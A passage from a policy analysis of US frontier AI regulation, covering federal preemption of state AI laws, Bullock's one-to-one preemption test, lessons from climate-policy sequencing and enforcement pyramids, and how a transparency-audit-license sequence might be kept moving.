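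A ceiling gives developers one set of definitions and one place to send reports. It also concentrates scarce expertise, since three states and the federal government would otherwise compete for the same few specialists. Bullock argues that only the federal government has the capacity to handle serious national security risks. Developers usually sell one model nationwide, so without a ceiling the strictest state can in effect set the rules for people in other states, who never voted for its legislature.

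Supporters of state laws reply that states can try things that Congress has not, as Illinois did with audits. States can also correct their mistakes. Colorado, for example, replaced a controversial law on algorithmic bias with a less burdensome one. Bullock points out that state AI laws have been much easier to pass than federal ones. But companies sell the same model in every state, so we learn more from these experiments about which rules officials can administer than about which rules prevent harm.

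State laws are also insurance against weak federal enforcement. Suppose that expected harm is 100 with no law and that the policies would leave these amounts:

| Policy | If federal enforcement is strong | If federal enforcement is weak |
|---|---|---|
| State laws only | 70 | 70 |
| Federal law as a ceiling | 40 | 90 |
| Federal law as a floor, with state laws kept | 38 | 68 |

With these invented numbers, replacing the state laws with a federal ceiling reduces expected harm only if the chance of strong enforcement is above 40 percent. Keeping the state laws alongside the federal one prevents 22 more units of harm if federal enforcement is weak, but only 2 more if it is strong, which may not justify the extra paperwork. People who agree about everything else can therefore reach opposite conclusions about preemption if they disagree about whether to trust the Commerce Department to enforce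 the law.

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' reports and seek penalties under the federal rules, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. This would add enforcers without adding more sets of rules. It would help if federal lawyers ignored violations, but not if the Commerce Department wrote weak rules, because the states would be enforcing those same rules.

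### The US dispute since 2025

In the summer of 2025, Congress considered a moratorium that would have blocked nearly all state laws specific to AI and, in Bullock's words, replaced them with "essentially nothing". The Senate rejected it almost unanimously.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. The order did not repeal any state law. EPIC, a privacy group that has opposed each federal attempt at preemption since then, argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC's claim is more clearly right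 about presidents acting alone than about agencies. A federal agency's regulations can displace state law, as they did in the Honda airbag case, but only within the powers Congress has given the agency.

The next attempts at preemption offered federal duties in exchange. The Great American AI Act draft, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

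Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was narrower. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reports. Trahan's office said the section targeted the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. Laws that apply to everyone, such as ordinary tort law, would remain.

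The Senate draft under negotiation in September would also have overridden state laws. Anthropic's draft, which became public in October, would have overridden some of them. After safety advocates objected, the company told The Next Web that the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

The direction changed in November, when Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act outline both proposed federal minimums that would let states keep stronger laws. Congress had passed none of these proposals by the first week of December, so the three state laws still stand.

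### Bullock's one-to-one test

Bullock proposes what he calls one-to-one preemption, a compromise between a floor and a broad ceiling. Congress would displace a state duty only where it created a federal duty of the same kind. A federal audit could replace the Illinois audit, for example, but could not justify removing a state's child safety law.

The Great American AI Act draft failed this test. It displaced any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, a phrase no earlier preemption law had used. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, because otherwise states could avoid preemption through clever wording. The Supreme Court took this approach in *National Meat Association v. Harris*, where it treated California's ban on selling meat from certain pigs as a command to slaughterhouses, which federal law did not allow states to regulate.

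By the same reasoning, a state law about chatbots and children might count as regulating development if a company could comply only by retraining its model. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have displaced a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, although the draft had no child safety rules of its own. The draft would also have blocked laws that states might pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029 in response to dangers nobody has seen yet. He considers the loss of those future laws more important than the loss of existing ones.

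Section 9 of the July FRONTIER Act came much closer, because the bill created federal duties in all three areas where it preempted state law. But a federal duty of the same kind might not cover the same companies. Suppose a developer earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI over three years, including on one frontier model. Illinois would require it to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. The July bill would remove both state duties without imposing the federal versions, because its middle tier required at least $1 billion of spending.

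The bill's ban on new state reporting duties left a similar gap for models below the compute threshold, and the gap would have grown if the Commerce Department had raised that threshold.

A useful one-to-one test would therefore also have to compare who is covered, when the duties start, and how strong they are. If Congress displaced a state audit requirement on the day it passed a law, but the federal audit system took two years to set up, developers would have no audit duty in between. Bullock's bargain also assumes robust federal rules, and a federal duty to publish one vague page a year would be the same kind of duty as the state's without matching its quality.

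### Deciding which rule is stronger

A federal floor avoids most of these gaps, because state duties stay in force wherever federal law requires less. But someone has to decide which rule is stronger, and a rule can be stronger in one respect and weaker in another.

The July FRONTIER Act counted the theft of a model as an incident even if nobody had been hurt. New York's definition requires death or injury, but its reporting deadline is 72 hours. Suppose a federal law adopted the July definition with a seven-day deadline. If courts compared the two laws as a whole, they might throw out New York's deadline because the state's definition is narrower. If they compared them feature by feature, the broader federal definition and the shorter state deadline would both remain in force.

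If thieves stole the hospital-hacking model, the developer would then have to report the theft to the federal government within seven days. If the thieves used the model and patients died, the developer would also have to report to New York within 72 hours. It could avoid the New York report only if the state recognized the federal rule as equivalent, and the state might refuse as long as the federal deadline was four days longer than its own.

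## The order in which policies are introduced

Congress could also pass a weak federal AI law first and tighten it later. Sequencing means ordering policies so that earlier ones make later ones easier or more effective. Unlike delay, it requires the earlier policy to remove an obstacle to the later one. If Congress required incident reports in 2027 and licenses in 2030, the three-year gap would help only if the reports removed an obstacle to licensing, such as officials' ignorance of how models fail.

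### From subsidies to carbon prices

Many economists consider a carbon price the cheapest way to cut emissions, but governments have often started with subsidies and standards. In 2017, Meckling, Sterner and Wagner explained in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* why this order can help. Support for clean energy creates companies that gain from climate policy and lobby for more of it. It also makes clean technology cheaper, so later cuts in emissions cost less. However, companies may collect more public money than they need, and a country may get stuck with an inefficient policy.

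Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017), in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, the working paper behind a journal article of 2018, sorted the obstacles into four groups. The AI counterparts in the last column are only analogies:

| Obstacle to stricter policy | Early climate policy that reduced it | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| High cost | Subsidies that made solar power cheaper | Public funding for better safety tests |
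| Strong opponents and few supporters | Subsidies that created a renewable energy industry | Audit rules that create an auditing industry |
| Officials' lack of expertise or authority | Air pollution rules that gave California's regulator a technical staff | Reporting rules that teach officials how developers work |
| Other places that do not act | A link between the carbon markets of California and Quebec | Shared testing rules with other countries |

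Germany's support for renewable electricity reduced the first three obstacles. In 2000, solar power needed support of about €500 per megawatt-hour. A law passed that year guaranteed producers a fixed long-term price. This gave manufacturers a protected market where they could cut their costs, and it gave new companies and investors a stake in renewable power while the big utilities were resisting it. The environment ministry, founded after the Chernobyl accident to handle nuclear safety, designed the law. Its staff had learned energy policy by working on an earlier renewables law. In the late 2000s, Germany raised its 2020 target for renewables from 20 to 30 percent of electricity, and it later set a target of at least 80 percent for 2050.

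The policy did not limit how much new solar capacity could claim the fixed price, so the surcharge that funded it rose from €35.9 per megawatt-hour in 2012 to €52.7 in 2013, and the public objected. The government switched to auctions to control the cost. By 2016 it had also exempted more than 2,100 companies, which used about a quarter of the country's electricity, from some or all of the surcharge. Without these exemptions, heavy industry might have blocked the policy.

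The link to carbon pricing is clearer in California. The agency that runs the state's carbon market had built its expertise over decades of regulating air quality. In 2010, renewable energy companies and some utilities helped defend the state's greenhouse gas law against a ballot initiative that would have effectively repealed it.

Pahle and colleagues call such a history a sequence only if a researcher can show that an obstacle existed, that the earlier policy helped to remove it, and that a stricter policy followed as a result. Otherwise, they write, "one event just happened to follow another."

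### What later tests found

The order in which countries introduce climate policies is well documented. *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) examined the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. Countries that adopted a national carbon price did so after almost every other type of climate policy, and took between 5 and 18 years on average to get there. Countries that already had more policies tended to set a higher price.

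These patterns fit the theory but do not prove it. A government that already plans a carbon price may adopt subsidies first to lessen its impact, in which case the planned price led to the subsidies rather than the reverse. The study also left out Sweden, Finland and other early adopters of carbon pricing because the lists of their policies were incomplete, and these countries may have introduced policies in a different order.

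Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle (2020) looked for the mechanism in the European carbon market, using documents and interviews with 19 experts, in *Starting low, reaching high?*. When the market began, officials lacked data on individual companies' emissions, and a pilot phase starting in 2005 gave them data and experience. Governments handed out nearly all the permits for free at first, so companies lobbied for more free permits instead of fighting the market. The EU later ended much of this free allocation, and from 2013 power companies generally had to buy their permits.

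Leipprand and colleagues also found early policies that made later ones harder. Spain, Italy, Bulgaria and the Czech Republic subsidized renewables so generously that costs soared. Their governments then slashed or suspended the subsidies, in some cases even for plants already built, and the industry lost many jobs. Early policies can also create opponents of later ones. Renewable energy associations and environmental groups at first withheld support from the carbon market, partly because they feared it would threaten the subsidies.

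A recent computer model of the US energy system tests a different part of the theory. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, compared starting with a carbon price and starting with subsidies. To reach the same long-term goal, a country that began with subsidies still needed a later carbon price of similar size. Peng, in *What About Emissions?*, gives these figures for the price needed in 2050:

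| Path | Carbon price in 2050, compared with pricing from the start |
|---|---|
| Subsidies, then a carbon price within 10 years | 11% higher |
| Subsidies for 20 years, then a carbon price | Up to 40% higher |
| On-and-off subsidies, then a late carbon price | 67% higher |

Subsidies made clean technology cheaper in the model but did little to shrink the oil and gas industries. A government that waits too long may therefore face the same opponents and need a harsher policy. The model covers costs and emissions, so it can't show how much political support the subsidies would win in the meantime.

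### Escalating against a single company

Sequencing concerns the order of laws. Gunningham and Sinclair apply a similar idea to the order of penalties for a company that breaks a rule. Their enforcement pyramid has persuasion at the bottom, followed by a warning letter, an administrative notice, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, and finally suspension and then loss of the company's license. The regulator starts at the bottom and moves up only if the company doesn't respond. Industry bodies, customers and other outsiders can take some of the steps.

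Gunningham and Sinclair's main example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry body that inspects American reactors. When plants fell behind, the Institute tried education, peer pressure and increasingly threatening letters. After five years of frustration, it turned to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant. Gunningham and Sinclair call the Commission the "gorilla in the closet" because the industry's milder measures depended on it.

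Five years was less reckless for a nuclear plant than it sounds, because federal inspectors were enforcing the terms of its license throughout. The industry body was asking for improvements beyond that minimum. An AI industry group that tried the same approach today would have no license terms to build on.

Gunningham and Sinclair reject gradual escalation in two situations. One is an imminent risk of irreversible or catastrophic damage. Suppose that a flaw has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident each month and that climbing the pyramid takes six months. The chance of an accident during the climb is:

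1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 5.9 percent

If the accident would cost $1 million, the expected cost of the climb is about $59,000, which may be worth paying to avoid a needless shutdown. If the accident would cost $10 billion, the expected cost is about $590 million, and the regulator should start near the top.

The other situation is when a regulator and a company deal with each other only once. Escalation works when both sides expect to meet again, because the company knows that ignoring a warning will bring a harsher response. A regulator will deal with the largest AI developers constantly, so it can usually respond gently at first to a late report or a vague safety framework. But it has only one chance to influence the release of an open-weight model, since nobody can recall the copies. It may also have only one chance with a start-up that releases a single model and then closes.

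An enforcement pyramid can also lack its middle steps. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have 14 days to tell their IVO how they planned to respond to its recommendations. The IVO would have another seven days to judge whether the plan was adequate, and the developer would then report to the Commerce Department. The July text has no corrective order as a middle step, but the November revision would add one.

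### The case for transparency, then audits, then licenses

For AI, the most natural sequence would start with published safety frameworks and incident reports, add audits, and end with licenses for the most capable models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) supports the general idea of introducing policies in sequence. It criticizes a federal plan from OpenAI for presenting "a sequence with unstated prerequisites" as a list of duties. The plan's risk evaluations, comparable reports and outside audits all rely on methods that nobody has developed yet.

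Disclosure should build officials' expertise, because frameworks and incident reports show what developers test for, what they miss and how models fail. The best precedent is the pilot phase of Europe's carbon market, which gave regulators data they could not otherwise have collected. But companies there reported their emissions in tons of carbon dioxide, whereas an AI developer can satisfy California's law with a vague framework, as xAI did. Germany's ministry learned by designing and running a policy, which suggests that officials need to make real decisions as well as read documents.

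Expertise plausibly makes audits meaningful, but it is not enough on its own. An audit needs a standard, and the generally accepted standards that Illinois relies on barely exist yet. Officials who had studied several years of frameworks could say what a good one contains. But expertise would not have fixed the audits in Gujarat, where plants chose and paid their own auditors. Audits also produce expertise, so delaying them until officials are fully prepared could slow the officials' learning.

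**Audits supply the criteria for licenses.** A licensing office has to decide which precautions are good enough. Audit reports would show which precautions developers can carry out and which ones fail in practice. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had no such record and no published test when it improvised a license requirement from export law. Some of the criteria would still rest on judgment, because audits can reveal which precautions prevent small failures, but there may be no catastrophes from which to learn what prevents large ones.

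The state laws look like the start of this sequence. California required transparency, and Illinois borrowed its wording and added audits. Those audits test a developer against its own framework, so they need a framework rule first. But California's law had been in force for only about seven months when Illinois acted, which left little time to learn from it. Bullock also describes a remarkable shift in the debate during those months, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, and reports that the model's hacking abilities led Representative Trahan to support a federal bill. By the test that Pahle and colleagues set, California's law removed a drafting obstacle for Illinois, but there is little evidence that it did more.

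### Why the sequence might fail

The most serious problem is time. If Congress had passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act to take effect on January 1, 2027, its deadlines could have worked out like this:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| End of June 2027 | Commerce Department issues rules for frameworks and IVOs |
| January 2028 | Large developers publish frameworks and hire auditors; first IVO gets its license (assumed) |
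| January 2029 | Largest developers must have retained an IVO |
| Mid-2029 | First IVO assessment reports are due |
| Mid-2031 | Officials have two years of reports on which to base license criteria |

Bullock wrote in July 2026 that AI could have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If the shorter estimate is right, those consequences would come before the first IVO report. He uses the same estimate to argue for starting early, since an agency can't build the necessary expertise in a few months. Both points are right, and together they favor taking some steps at the same time. The July bill would do this to a degree by requiring frameworks and compliance audits by the same deadline and letting the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders from the start. That would follow Gunningham and Sinclair's exception for catastrophic harm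 while keeping the slower steps for everything else.

Weak early rules may also prevent stronger ones from following. Legislators who have passed a transparency law can tell voters that they have dealt with AI, and may then move on to other subjects. Preemption would make this worse. If a federal law set modest duties and blocked stricter state laws, as the July bill would have done, states could not pass stronger rules when Congress failed to.

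Developers may also cite their compliance with existing rules as a reason to oppose new ones. A company that has published a framework and paid for audits can argue that a license would add only delay. Auditors might also object if government testing threatened to replace their work, much as some renewable energy groups once distrusted the carbon market. But compliance can also lead companies to support stricter rules. Leipprand and colleagues' interviewees said that some power companies had begun to press for a stricter carbon market. An AI developer that already takes expensive precautions might likewise support a license that forced its rivals to do the same. It is unknown which effect would be stronger.

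### Keeping a sequence moving

A legislature that starts with a weak law can write later steps into it. What matters most is what happens if the legislature never returns to the subject:

| Provision in the first law | Result if Congress does nothing more |
|---|---|
| Developers' duties expire | Federal duties disappear |
| The ban on state laws expires | States can regulate again |
| Nothing expires | Duties and ban both stay as they are |
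| Stricter duties start on a fixed date | Duties get stricter |

**Expiry dates** can help or hurt regulation, depending on what expires. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* summarizes a Senate bill that would create a federal evaluation program and end it after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Congress would get a plan for a permanent system within 360 days and updates at least once a year, so it would be well informed when deciding on renewal. But opponents of regulation could end the program just by blocking renewal. The three-year limit on preemption in the Great American AI Act draft has the opposite effect, because supporters of a single national rule would have to return to Congress and offer something in exchange for an extension. The July FRONTIER Act sets no expiry date for either its duties or its preemption.

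**Powers to tighten rules** let officials act without a new law. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, officials would have to review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year and could make them stricter. An organization applying to become an IVO would have to explain how its methods would keep up with the technology, and it would lose its license if those methods became obsolete.

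Officials could narrow the set of developers who must comply but not widen it, because the bill lets them raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan also mentions only increases. Yet the bill also requires officials to set each threshold at the level that best captures dangerous models, taking better algorithms into account. If smaller models became dangerous, officials could make the duties stricter, but they could not extend them to developers below the thresholds. Letting officials move the thresholds in either direction, with a public explanation each time, would better fit the bill's stated purpose.

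Such powers are useful only if officials use them. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official in charge, and a Secretary with little interest in AI safety could let every review end without a change.

**Automatic triggers** reduce this dependence on officials. The European carbon market withdraws permits by formula when the surplus gets too large, without a yearly vote. An AI law could require licenses once any model passed a certain test of hacking ability, or once developers had reported a certain number of serious incidents. But these triggers would give developers a reason to test less or report fewer incidents, so the government or an assigned auditor should run the tests.

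A fixed date is harder to manipulate, but legislators can postpone it. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI when the technical standards were late. Legislators can make postponement less tempting by specifying in the law what happens if the preparations aren't finished.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to retain an IVO one year after the Commerce Department licensed the first one with room for a client. If the Department never licensed one, the duty would never begin. Congress could close this gap by requiring the Department to assess the developers itself if no IVO was ready by a set date.
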